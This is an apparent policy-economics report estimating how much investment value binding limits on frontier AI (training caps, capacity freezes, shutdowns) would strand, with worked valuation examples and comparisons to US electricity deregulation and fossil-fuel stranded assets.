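# Estimating how much value limits on frontier AI would strand

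## What limits on frontier AI are and who would lose by them

A frontier AI limit is a binding national or international rule that stops or slows the development of the most capable AI models. Researchers have drafted several since 2025, mostly as agreements that the United States and China would lead, but none is in force. Such a limit would reduce the value of investments that chip buyers, data center developers, power suppliers, banks and shareholders made expecting AI to keep growing. Some of them would ask governments for compensation. The size of their losses would depend first on what the rule forbids, which varies considerably between proposals.

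### Training and running a model

A frontier model is a neural network, stored as a file of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. To set the weights, a computer feeds the network text or other data, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This is called training. Developers then usually train the model further on narrower tasks, which is called post-training. They measure the computation used in all this training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

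Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, against only a few to run it. Inference still fills data centers, because a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once. Training also requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Inspectors can use this difference, since chips connected by slow cables can run a model but can hardly train a large one.

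The same chip can be used for training and for inference, so a ban on large training runs would still leave its owner with inference work. The owner's loss depends on how much of that work is available to replace the banned training.

### Training cap, capacity freeze, shutdown

A training cap is the mildest of the three limits compared here. It bans training above a set amount of computation but lets existing chips keep running existing models. The most detailed proposal built around a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training of older models above 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Officials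 could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Developers already train models above that cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the cap in under three hours. The cap would therefore end large training runs for the owners of such clusters.

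Scher and colleagues would also have governments gather AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Large data centers would mostly stay where they are, but inspectors could limit the speed of the chips or the links between them, which may cut earnings even from permitted work. Smaller clusters may have to move, and chips in any building that can't be properly secured would have to, leaving the landlord with an empty hall. The agreement would also ban research into better AI chips. This would help owners somewhat, because much of a chip's fall in value comes from the arrival of a better one, so existing chips would go out of date more slowly.

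Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap but would have governments raise it in steps as certain conditions are met. The agreement's first term would last five years, while a new organization works out those conditions. If governments cannot agree on them, they may extend the term by two years or let the agreement end.

For owners, the difference between a five-year cap and a permanent one is large, but it varies by asset. Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, so most chips installed when a five-year cap began would be worn out or obsolete before it ended. Land, buildings and grid connections would remain. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse could use the time before then to prepare to expand. A company with that plan would keep its sites.

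A capacity freeze combines the training cap with a halt to new AI chips and data centers beyond those already installed. Scher and colleagues would instead let officials limit yearly chip production, with room to replace aging chips and expand modestly. They mention a full ban on new chips only as an alternative in case governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. They object to that ban because it would forfeit whatever the chips could have earned in permitted uses.

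New York already has something like a partial freeze, a one-year moratorium on new data centers that it imposed in July 2026. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported fears among AI advocates that Democrats across the country would add similar restrictions. By early December a state law with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*. The moratorium covers only new construction in one state, so a company it blocks can build in another, an option it would not have under an international freeze.

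A freeze hurts chipmakers and builders most. It could help a company that already has its chips installed, because the rent on existing chips should rise if demand for inference keeps growing and nobody may add capacity.

The harshest limit is a shutdown, in which owners must switch off, surrender or destroy their AI chips. None of these authors proposes starting with one. Scher and colleagues keep it as a backstop, requiring chips to stay off when inspectors cannot rule out prohibited training. Under their plan, a state that left the agreement would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them for good. Barnett calls powering chips off a last resort, because it ends the economic benefits of inference and makes restraint significantly more costly.

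A cap may lead to a shutdown more easily than it seems. Both papers exempt inference because existing models are not yet too dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues made that judgment, with some hedging, about the models of August 2025, and Barnett repeated it a year later. It would no longer hold for a model that could automate AI research. Barnett points out that such a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, on a cluster of a few chips, and governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training. If monitoring on that scale proved impossible, the remaining option would be to switch the hardware off. A later limit may therefore have to cover more hardware.

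### What the proposals offer owners

The drafts describe thresholds and inspectors in great detail but contain almost nothing about compensating owners. Finke and Barnett both discuss economic costs, but neither proposes paying anyone for them. Barnett observes that large investments, including the data centers now being built, are based on the assumption that progress will continue, and expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. Demanding compensation would be a natural part of that lobbying, though Barnett does not make this point.

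*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its articles on training, chip consolidation, production and disputes do not provide for payment. Under the article on disputes, a state may have to give up AI hardware only as a penalty for breaking the treaty.

Scher and colleagues come closest, in two passages. In the first, they suggest that the United States could consolidate chips under the Takings Clause of its Constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. In the second, they describe "storage and compensation programs". Governments could buy chips outright, or owners could keep them in a monitored facility in return for incentives such as subsidized electricity. Owners would get a reduced price for broken chips, so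 that officials could certify the chips' destruction.

Neither passage gives a sum, and the second offers less compensation than it seems to. Scher and colleagues rate these programs as very useful for rounding up clusters of 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give no rating at 10,000 or more. The payments are meant to get small, hard-to-find owners to come forward. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, cannot hide, so they don't need that incentive. Under this plan they might receive nothing, although they would have the most to lose.

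### Who holds what

When an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic spends a dollar on computing, it pays a cloud company, often under a multi-year contract. That company may be a hyperscaler, such as Microsoft or Amazon, or a neocloud, a younger firm such as CoreWeave that rents out AI chips and often borrows heavily to buy them. The cloud company uses the dollar to pay for its chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and for electricity, interest to its lenders, and rent if it does not own the building.

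Suppose a limit leads the lab to stop paying. The cloud company loses the revenue, and its chips are worth less because they will earn less. The lender holds a loan that those earnings were supposed to repay. The landlord has a tenant who is less certain to pay rent, and shares in all of these companies may fall. Each of these losses is real, but they all come from the same missing dollar, so adding them up counts it several times.

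Contracts determine who bears the loss. Under a take-or-pay term, which obliges a lab to pay for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it, the lab bears the loss as long as it stays solvent. Without such a term, the loss falls on the cloud company, or on its lender if the company fails. The chipmaker keeps what customers have already paid for chips but stands to lose future orders.

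| Owner | Main assets | Training cap | Capacity freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Models, computing contracts | No larger successors; existing models still earn | Also no room to serve many more customers | Models earn nothing |
| Cloud company | Chips, data centers, customer contracts | Training clusters need inference work | New sites stand idle; installed chips may grow scarce | Chips earn nothing |
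| Chipmaker | Designs, stock, orders | Fewer orders | Orders stop | Orders stop |
| Landlord | Buildings, leases | Sites that inspectors cannot secure lose tenants | Unfinished sites lose their purpose | Tenants need another use for the space or leave |
| Power supplier | Plants, supply contracts | Little change if inference fills the gap | Planned plants lose an expected buyer | Existing demand disappears |
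| Lender | Loans to the others | Weak borrowers at risk | Loans for construction at risk | Loans against chips at risk |

The public is sometimes the lender. The US government has backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts the loan as part of a bailout already under way. If a limit idled those data centers and the plant lost its customer, taxpayers could bear part of the loss even before any owner sought compensation.

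### Loss, market value and compensation

Stranded value is the value that an asset or contract loses because of the limit. It is measured against a baseline, the course of events without the limit, which includes any losses that were coming anyway. Salvage value is what the asset is still worth under the limit, in its best permitted use or on resale. Book value, an accounting figure, is what the asset cost minus the depreciation the owner has charged so far.

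The terms of a limit can raise or lower salvage value. Scher and colleagues would forbid unauthorized resale of parts from broken or surplus chips and would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, which would exclude some of the most likely buyers. Governments could also create a use for stranded hardware. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper about a market collapse rather than a limit, urges Congress to turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. Such a cloud could still run existing models after a training cap.

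The value a limit strands can differ widely from the loss a company records. For example, a hypothetical cloud company bought chips for $100 million two years ago and writes them off evenly over five years, so their book value is $60 million. Without a limit, their future earnings would be worth $75 million today. If a training cap leaves the chips usable only for inference, their salvage value is $40 million. The stranded value is therefore $35 million, but the company records a loss of only $20 million because accountants start from book value.

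The company still owes $50 million on a loan for which the lender can claim only the chips. The lender can now recover $40 million, so it loses $10 million. The shareholders lose their entire $25 million stake in the chips. Together, the lender and shareholders lose the same $35 million.

The company's stock market value falls by $115 million, far more than the $35 million that owners lose on the chips. The fall includes $90 million that investors had been paying for the company's expected growth value, meaning profits from data centers it had not yet built. They now think those profits will never come. The government pays $5 million to help move the chips to a monitored site and owes nothing more, so the compensation bill for the same rule and the same chips is $5 million.

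If the rule had been a shutdown with no resale allowed, the stranded value would have been the full $75 million. The shares would have lost the same $115 million in value as under the cap, because the cap alone had already wiped out the shareholders' stake in the chips. The lender would have borne all of the extra loss. A government that seized the chips might have faced a claim far larger than $5 million.

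## How stranded value is calculated

The example of the cloud company took two figures as given: what its chips would have earned without a limit, and what they could still earn under one. Most of the work in estimating stranded value goes into finding those two figures. The formula that connects them is short:

Stranded value = present value of earnings in the baseline − present value of earnings in the best permitted use − costs avoided

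Earnings are revenue minus the cost of running the asset, such as electricity, staff and floor space. The present value of future earnings is the sum that would be worth as much to the owner today. It is smaller than the earnings because the owner can invest money in hand and because future earnings may never arrive. The second term, salvage value, is the most the owner could net from the asset through any legal option. Costs avoided are other payments the owner would have made in the baseline but can now cancel, such as the last installments on an unfinished building. Any new spending the limit forces on the owner, such as the cost of moving chips to a monitored site, adds to stranded value.

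The formula excludes the price the owner paid, since that money is gone with or without the limit. It also excludes loan repayments, which only affect who bears the loss.

### A server rack under a training cap

Suppose a cloud company owns a rack of AI chips with three years of useful life left. It rents the rack to a lab for training at $1.4 million a year and spends $400,000 a year running it, so it earns $1 million a year. The company expects a return of 10% a year on investments this risky. At that rate, $1 million received a year from now is worth $909,000 today, because $909,000 invested at 10% would grow to $1 million. The second year's $1 million is worth $826,000 today and the third year's is worth $751,000. The baseline earnings therefore have a total present value of $2.49 million.

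A training cap now forbids the lab's work, but inference customers will pay $900,000 a year for the rack. Inspectors also limit the speed of the chips, which reduces their power use and lowers running costs to $300,000 a year. The rack therefore earns $600,000 a year after running costs, worth $1.49 million today. A buyer has offered $1.2 million for it, so the company does better to keep it. The company also cancels a planned $100,000 purchase of faster cables that only training needs.

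The stranded value is $2.49 million minus $1.49 million minus $0.1 million, or about $0.9 million. Under a shutdown with no resale, the rack would earn nothing and the stranded value would be about $2.4 million.

The inference rent is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. The correct figure is the rent after the cap takes effect, when every other owner of training chips is also looking for inference customers. Using today's rent would understate the loss unless demand for inference grows quickly enough to absorb all those chips. Under a capacity freeze, using today's rent could overstate the loss, since a shortage might push the rent above today's level.

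### Three methods, four answers

The formula is a form of discounted cash flow, the standard way to value a business asset. It requires forecasts of rents and running costs for years ahead, with and without the limit, and the owner usually knows more about these than the official checking the claim. Regulators have often preferred methods that rely more on records.

A cost-based method starts from what the asset cost and subtracts its salvage value. If the company bought the rack for $3 million two years ago and writes it off evenly over five years, its book value is $1.8 million and the loss is $0.3 million. An auditor can check the book value in an afternoon, but it depends on the owner's accounting. If the company had written the rack off over six years instead, the book value would be $2 million and the loss $0.5 million. Replacement cost avoids this problem. It is the price today of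 equipment that would do the same work for the same three years. If that price is $2.2 million, the loss is $0.7 million. The price has to come from before the limit, because the limit will change it.

The lost-revenue method compares the rent the owner would have received with the rent it will now receive. Contracts and invoices show what the owner would have received, so it has less room to exaggerate. The rack brings in $500,000 less rent a year, a loss with a present value of $1.2 million. This overstates the company's actual loss of $0.9 million because the method ignores the savings on electricity and cables.

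| Method | Loss under training cap | Loss under shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Book value less salvage | $0.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Replacement cost less salvage | $0.7 million | $2.2 million |
| Lost revenue | $1.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Discounted cash flow | $0.9 million | $2.4 million |

The largest estimate for the cap is four times the smallest. Lost revenue is least accurate under a shutdown because it doesn't subtract the power costs the owner no longer pays. Book value understates the loss here because the rack was expected to earn more than it cost. For a bad investment, it overstates the loss, since the accounts may not yet reflect an earlier fall in market value. A domestic court or investment-treaty tribunal deciding the claims can therefore change the compensation owed a great deal by choosing a method, and owners of good and bad assets will want different ones.

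### Discount rate and horizon

The discount rate is the yearly return used to convert future money into present value, 10% in the example. It has little effect on the rack's stranded value under the cap, which would be $1 million at 5% and $0.7 million at 20%. The horizon, the number of years of earnings that count, has a much larger effect. The stranded value is $0.3 million if better chips would have made the rack worthless after one year, and $1.4 million if it would have stayed useful for five.

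The stranded value of long-lived assets is sensitive to both the discount rate and the length of the limit. If a data center building loses $1 million a year for 30 years, the present value of the loss is $15.4 million at a 5% discount rate, $9.4 million at 10% and $5 million at 20%. If the limit lasts only five years, as the first term of Finke's proposed agreement would, and the building is then leased again, the loss at 10% falls to $3.8 million. Debates about buildings or power plants should therefore focus on these two assumptions, while debates about chips should focus on how long the chips would have stayed useful.

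Owners have an incentive to use a higher discount rate when deciding whether to invest than when claiming for lost earnings. They require a high return on an investment because demand for AI may be lower than expected, but they can claim more if they discount the lost earnings at a low rate, as if those earnings had been safe. A consistent estimate uses one rate for both. It can also account for the risk in the forecast, by averaging good and bad outcomes, but the discount rate must then leave out the extra return for that risk. Otherwise, the estimate counts the risk twice and comes out too low.

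### Commitments and backlogs

The buyer discloses a purchase commitment as money it has promised to pay, and the seller discloses the same contract as backlog, meaning revenue from signed contracts that it has yet to earn. Anyone who adds up figures from both companies will count the contract twice.

Suppose a lab has agreed to buy $100 million of computing from a cloud company and expects to earn $120 million from it. Supplying the computing would cost the cloud company $70 million, none of which it has spent yet. Without a limit, the lab would make a profit of $20 million and the cloud company a profit of $30 million. Then a shutdown makes it impossible to supply the computing.

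If the contract lapses, the two companies lose their expected profits, which total $50 million. If a take-or-pay term means the lab has to pay anyway, the lab loses $100 million instead of making $20 million, so it is $120 million worse off. The cloud company collects $100 million without supplying anything, so it is $70 million better off. Together they still lose $50 million, because the term only changes how the loss is divided. Adding the lab's commitment to the cloud company's backlog would have put the loss at $200 million.

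The joint loss rises to $120 million if the cloud company has already spent the $70 million on chips that now have no other use, because it can no longer avoid that cost. The total is again the same whether or not the lab pays. How much suppliers have already spent is therefore far more informative than the headline size of a contract. An estimate can include the value of the chips or the value of the contract they serve, but not both, because the chips would have earned their money through that contract.

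### Losses that were coming anyway

Every calculation so far has assumed that AI would have kept earning well without a limit. Many investors doubt that. In October 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) estimated that if AI providers keep spending as they do now, over $3.5 trillion of what they put into infrastructure could face impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that companies would have to write down assets that can no longer earn back their cost. The estimate assumes no limit on AI, so the impairment would result from companies having built too much.

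*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) gives the fullest account of the arithmetic. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide from 2025 through 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to cover the announced spending and its financing costs and earn 12% a year on the capital. Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, because most of what customers pay for AI goes to companies that sell models, software and services. That leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

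An investment that returns 6% when its owner hoped for 12% has still earned back its cost, so the gap does not measure loss. The calculation also stops in 2030, although chips bought that year will keep earning for several more years, and buildings for decades. *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026) reports that Gartner does not expect the 12% return before the end of 2032. If the return did arrive around then, much of the gap would reflect a delay.

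The estimate also depends heavily on how Gartner divides AI revenue between data center owners and everyone else. Hong reports that Gartner credits no more than 30% to the underlying investments. For that share to yield $3.6 trillion, total AI revenue through 2030 would have to be about $12 trillion, so Hong's $4.4 trillion total is probably a yearly figure for 2030. If owners got half of the $12 trillion, the gap would shrink from $4.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. A hyperscaler that uses its own chips to improve its search engine or sell more advertising may also earn money that isn't counted as AI revenue.

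The condition about spending is the most important one for a limit. Gartner expects $6 trillion of the $7.5 trillion to be spent between 2027 and 2030, leaving about $1.5 trillion for 2025 and 2026. Even if companies wrote off all of that $1.5 trillion, at least $2 trillion of the $3.5 trillion at risk would have to come from equipment that nobody had bought by the end of 2026. Companies that saw the losses coming would presumably buy less of it, and a capacity freeze that began in 2027 would stop them from buying any. If an investment would have lost money, the freeze saves its owner more in costs than it takes away in earnings, so the formula gives a negative stranded value.

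For these reasons, $3.5 trillion is a poor forecast for a world without a limit, and it would be wrong to subtract it from an estimate of what a limit would strand. It does show that the baseline should include a serious chance of a slump. Suppose a slump had already begun, so that the rack would earn only $700,000 a year from training without the cap and $500,000 from inference under it. The company might compare the $1 million a year it used to earn with the $500,000 it earns now and claim a loss of $1.1 million. But the slump would have caused about $750,000 of that loss even without the cap. The cap is responsible for the remaining $400,000 or so, less than half of what it strands when business is good. If a slump and a boom were equally likely when the cap began, the best estimate would be the midpoint, about $650,000.

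Charging the whole $1.1 million to the cap would make governments insure investments that were already failing, and the worst investors would gain the most. The problem is especially serious for neoclouds, because Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030. Their chips would still have value in the baseline, since a buyer could take over a failed neocloud and keep the chips running, but the original shareholders' stakes would have been worth little anyway.

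Once a limit is in force, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Owners will argue that the market would have boomed and governments that it would have slumped, and both will be able to cite respectable forecasts. Governments could reduce such disputes by setting a baseline before they announce the limit, using contracts, rents and second-hand prices at a fixed date.

### What happened when the US deregulated electricity

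American regulators faced nearly the same problem in the 1990s. Electric utilities had built expensive power plants when they were monopolies and regulators set prices high enough to cover the utilities' costs. Then the federal government and many states opened the market to competition. Prices seemed sure to fall, leaving some plants unable to earn back their cost. The utilities called the shortfall stranded costs and asked to recover it.

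In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which let utilities charge wholesale customers who left for another supplier. It used a lost-revenue formula, which Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues (1998), in *The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization*, explain term by term:

SCO = (RSE − CMVE) × L

SCO is the stranded cost obligation, what the departing customer owes. RSE, the revenue stream estimate, is the average yearly revenue from that customer over the previous three years, minus what the utility will still collect for transmitting power to it. CMVE, the competitive market value estimate, is what the utility can get by selling the same power to someone else. L is the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer. If a customer paid $10 million a year for power that would now sell for $7 million, and would have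 stayed for five more years, it owes $3 million a year for five years, which totals $15 million, or $11.4 million after discounting at 10%.

The three terms match the baseline, the best permitted use and the horizon. Avoided costs are missing, and *Stranded Cost Recovery* (Maloney, McCormick and McGowan, 1996) criticizes the order for this because an asset's value depends on cash flow, not revenue. The objection is much weaker when the plant keeps running than when it closes, because a running plant burns the same fuel whoever buys the power, so the utility's lost revenue equals its lost earnings. For closures, FERC capped the utility's claim at what the customer would have contributed to the utility's fixed costs, which is revenue minus running costs. The same cap would reduce the lost-revenue figure for the rack under a shutdown from $3.5 million to $2.5 million, which is close to the right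 answer.

Two other features of the order would be useful for AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities* normally limits a utility's claim to the notice period if the contract lets the customer leave after giving notice. A cloud company would likewise find it hard to claim for the whole life of its chips if its customer could have left after a year. The regulation also lets a customer who suspects that the utility has understated the power's market value to inflate its claim take over the power and try to sell it for more. Governments could claim a similar right to rent out or resell chips that an owner has declared nearly worthless.

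The formula works less well where no contract sets an end date for L. Basheda and colleagues argue that it is badly suited to cases where a city takes over the local power network and then buys electricity elsewhere. They had worked for a utility in such a case, so they had an interest in the question. FERC chose to calculate each sum once and never correct it. It accepted that later corrections would in theory be more accurate, but thought they would prolong uncertainty and disputes.

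Most states instead compared a plant's book value with its market value. In the simplest case, given by Basheda and colleagues, a plant that cost $50 million and is expected to earn $40 million in the open market has $10 million of stranded costs. To find the market value, a state could forecast decades of power prices or have the utility sell the plant. California and Massachusetts required sales. With an auction, officials don't have to forecast prices, and the sale price includes value they may overlook. At one Massachusetts site, the buyer of an old oil-fired generator planned to mothball it and build a gas plant there. An idle data center with a large grid connection may attract the same kind of buyer. But if many owners sold at once just after a limit took effect, auction prices could be very low.

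*Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, found that national forecasts ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, though most fell between $100 billion and $200 billion. Three careful forecasts were close together. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated $72 billion to $104 billion, the consultancy Resource Data International $122 billion, and the credit rating agency Moody's $136 billion. Oak Ridge's estimate is the lowest because it subtracts the tax utilities would save by writing off their losses, at a rate of 35%. Adding the tax back gives roughly $110 billion to $160 billion, a range that includes the other two estimates.

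Offsetting gains made an even bigger difference. Some utilities owned old, paid-off plants or cheap hydroelectric dams that would earn more in an open market than under regulation. Cohen argues that a national total should subtract such gains. In the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, Resource Data International put the total before offsets at $202 billion, including $86 billion from nuclear plants. Its figure in Cohen's survey, after offsets, is $80 billion lower. A freeze on AI capacity would also produce winners, including owners of installed chips whose rents rise. An estimate would be too high if it included only the losers, who are the ones with a reason to come forward.

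The close agreement among the three careful forecasts is weak evidence that they were right, since all three assumed that competition would bring prices down. Energy forecasts had already failed badly in some states, which had made utilities sign long contracts at prices based on forecasts of oil at up to $100 a barrel. In 1998 oil cost less than $15. Contracts to buy power made up 30% of stranded costs in Resource Data International's estimate. In California, forecasts later proved too low when wholesale power prices rose severalfold during the crisis of 2000 and 2001. A high market price reduces stranded costs, so a sum fixed in 1998 on the expectation of cheap power could have paid a utility for a loss it never suffered.

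Basheda and colleagues counted at least eighteen states that were deregulating by 1998, most of which had chosen to let utilities recover all or almost all of their stranded costs. Customers generally paid through a surcharge on their bills. Rhode Island set its surcharge at 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and planned to recalculate it once utilities had auctioned their plants. Texas law called for an early estimate that would later be corrected to a final figure. Opponents challenged FERC's formula in the D.C. Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, but the formula was still in the federal regulations in 2026.

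Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whose forecast was best, because there is no record of the prices regulators would have set without deregulation. Correcting a payment later, using actual market prices, removes the error in forecasting what the asset earns under the new rules, but the payment still depends on an assumed baseline. Such a correction would be useful for AI chips, because nobody knows what inference will earn after a cap, and a few years of actual rents would show this.

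### Fossil fuels

Economists have also estimated how much value climate policy would strand. Climate policy is a closer parallel to limits on AI than the electricity case is, because it would be international and most of the losses would come in the future. Three studies estimated totals between $1.4 trillion and $17 trillion.

Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (2018), used a computer model of the world's economy, energy use and climate. They assumed that investors expect fossil fuel demand to follow an International Energy Agency forecast. They compared this with a scenario in which the world adopts policies to keep warming below 2°C and low-cost producers rush to sell what they have. In that scenario, assets worth $12 trillion would lose their value by 2035. Discounting at 10% reduces the loss to $4 trillion, a third of that.

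They then replaced the agency's forecast with the model's own projection as the baseline. In that projection, demand for fossil fuels falls short of the agency's forecast even without new policy, because solar power and electric cars are already spreading. Against this baseline, the same policies strand $9 trillion, or $3 trillion after discounting. Technology therefore caused a quarter of the original loss, and investors who had believed the agency's forecast would have suffered that part even without the policies. Given Gartner's warning, some of the loss attributed to limits on AI might also happen without them, though the cause would be overbuilding.

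Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) built their estimate from 43,439 oil and gas fields, each with its own production cost. Their model calculates which fields would still be profitable as demand and prices fall, and compares each field's expected profits over 15 years with and without new climate policies. In their main case, which assumes that the European Union and East Asia carry out their plans to reach net-zero emissions, the lost profits are worth $1.4 trillion at a discount rate of 6%. The study shares its energy model and several researchers with the one by Mercure and colleagues, so the two aren't independent. The 2022 total is lower partly because it leaves out coal and assumes weaker policies.

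In their paper, lost revenue was also on average four times as large as lost profit. Revenue includes workers' wages and suppliers' income, so it counts more than the owners' losses. Studies that value output can reach still higher totals. *Stranded assets could exact steep costs on fossil energy producers and investors* (Dwortzan, 2022) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that valued the fuel left unproduced at $21.5 trillion to $30.6 trillion.

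Semieniuk and colleagues also traced the losses from the fields to the companies that operate them, then to those companies' corporate shareholders, and finally to governments and individuals. The total stays at $1.4 trillion at every stage because each stage assigns the same loss to different owners. Counting the loss again on the balance sheets of the financial firms it passes through would have raised the total by as much as $400 billion. The larger total would help a bank regulator see which firms might fail, but a government that used it to set compensation would pay some people twice.

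Hansen (2022), in *Stranded assets and reduced profits*, valued the world's fossil fuel reserves much as the companies themselves would, and found that policies to hold warming to 1.5°C or 1.8°C would cut the reserves' value by 37% to 50%, or $13 trillion to $17 trillion. He treats the companies' loss of future profits separately. Reserves are existing assets, but part of a company's future profit would come from investments it has not yet made. The same distinction applies in AI between installed chips and the expected growth value of unbuilt data centers.

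| Study | What it values | Discount rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercure and colleagues, agency's forecast as baseline | Fossil fuel assets to 2035 | None | $12 trillion |
| The same | The same | 10% | $4 trillion |
| Mercure and colleagues, own projection as baseline | The same | 10% | $3 trillion |
| Semieniuk and colleagues | Profits from oil and gas fields over 15 years | 6% | $1.4 trillion |
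| Hansen | Fossil fuel reserves | As companies value them | $13–17 trillion |

Hansen found that between 51% and 63% of the loss comes from fuel that producers would still extract and sell, but at lower prices. Chips could lose value in the same way. If a training cap pushes many of them into the inference market at once, rents may fall for every owner, including companies that never trained a model. An estimate that covered only training clusters would leave out this loss, which could be the larger part of the total.

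The case for including such a loss in a compensation bill is less clear, because when inference rents fall, the companies that rent chips save what the owners lose. Mercure and colleagues found a similar pattern in energy, where countries that import fuel gained and exporters lost, while world economic output changed by less than 1%. If governments compensated chip owners for every fall in rents, they might reasonably ask the owners' customers, who gained from lower rents, to contribute.

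## Chips and data centers already built

Chips and data centers in use are the easiest part of stranded value to check, because their owners have paid for them and most report the spending every quarter. By the end of 2026, the world's stock will probably be worth somewhat more than $1 trillion after depreciation. Two rough estimates, one based on spending and the other on chip counts, both come to about that much. It is harder to estimate how much of that value a limit would strand.

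### The stock from spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do most of the spending. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), their capital expenditure, the money they put into property and equipment, passed $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and their guidance for the full year totals $720–740 billion. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes hyperscaler spending as growing by a fairly steady 70% a year. At that rate, the four companies would have spent about $425 billion in 2025 and $147 billion in 2023.

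Some of this money went into warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers, and the guidance does not separate these from AI. In the third quarter of 2026, $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to businesses other than its cloud division. That is 13% of what all four companies spent, so an AI share of 80% leaves only 7% for all other non-AI spending, which may be too little. AI spending in earlier years can be estimated from Nvidia's data center revenue, which Epoch AI lists as $47.5 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024 and $115 billion in the next. If hyperscalers bought 60% of that, and Nvidia equipment made up 65% of their AI spending, they spent about $44 billion on AI in 2023 and $106 billion in 2024, plus whatever Google paid for chips of its own design. The table below therefore assumes AI shares of 30% for 2023, 50% for 2024 and 65% for 2025.

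The 65% comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which told investors that servers and networking equipment took about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 and data centers the other 35%. Alphabet generally depreciates the equipment over six years and the data centers over seven to 40. The table applies the same split to all four companies, uses a 20-year life for data centers, and treats each year's purchases as made in the middle of the year.

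| Year | Capital spending | Assumed AI share | AI spending | Servers, value left at end of 2026 | Data centers, value left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $147 billion | 30% | $44 billion | $12 billion | $13 billion | $25 billion |
| 2024 | $250 billion | 50% | $125 billion | $47 billion | $38 billion | $86 billion |
| 2025 | $425 billion | 65% | $276 billion | $135 billion | $89 billion | $224 billion |
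| 2026 | $730 billion | 80% | $584 billion | $348 billion | $199 billion | $547 billion |
| Total | | | $1,029 billion | $542 billion | $340 billion | $882 billion |

(Rounding explains the small differences in the sums.)

More than 60% of the remaining value comes from 2026. Because the stock is new, the assumed life of a server has a small effect on the total. Writing servers off over three years instead of six would lower the total from $882 billion to $759 billion, or by 14%. Assuming an AI share of 70% instead of 80% in 2026 would lower it by $68 billion.

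Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) provides a check on the table's method. Alphabet owned $321 billion of property and equipment after depreciation in June 2026, up from $247 billion six months earlier. It accounts for about 27% of the four companies' spending guidance. If the others own property in the same proportion to their guidance, the four together owned about $1.2 trillion in June, for AI and everything else. The table's method gives roughly $600 billion for AI on that date, or about half the total. That share seems plausible for companies that also run warehouses and a large older cloud business.

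Part of the $882 billion will not yet be in use at the end of the year. The guidance implies spending of about $215 billion in the fourth quarter, of which perhaps $170 billion is for AI. If equipment takes a quarter to install, the four companies will have about $710 billion of AI property running and the rest not yet installed.

### Neoclouds, China and the rest of the world

By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers (these four and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the four own two-thirds, the world's stock comes to about $1.3 trillion, of which $1.07 trillion would be running. Before depreciation, purchases in 2025 and 2026 account for $1.3 trillion of the spending on that stock, a little less than the $1.5 trillion that Gartner's forecast implies for those years.

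The remaining third is split among China, Oracle and a range of smaller owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, which would make China's share of the running stock about $110 billion. Oracle might have $45 billion. That leaves around $200 billion for neoclouds, governments, smaller companies and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. These amounts are rougher than the world total because they treat shares of computing power as shares of cost. If Chinese chips do less work for their price, China's share of the cost would be larger than 10%.

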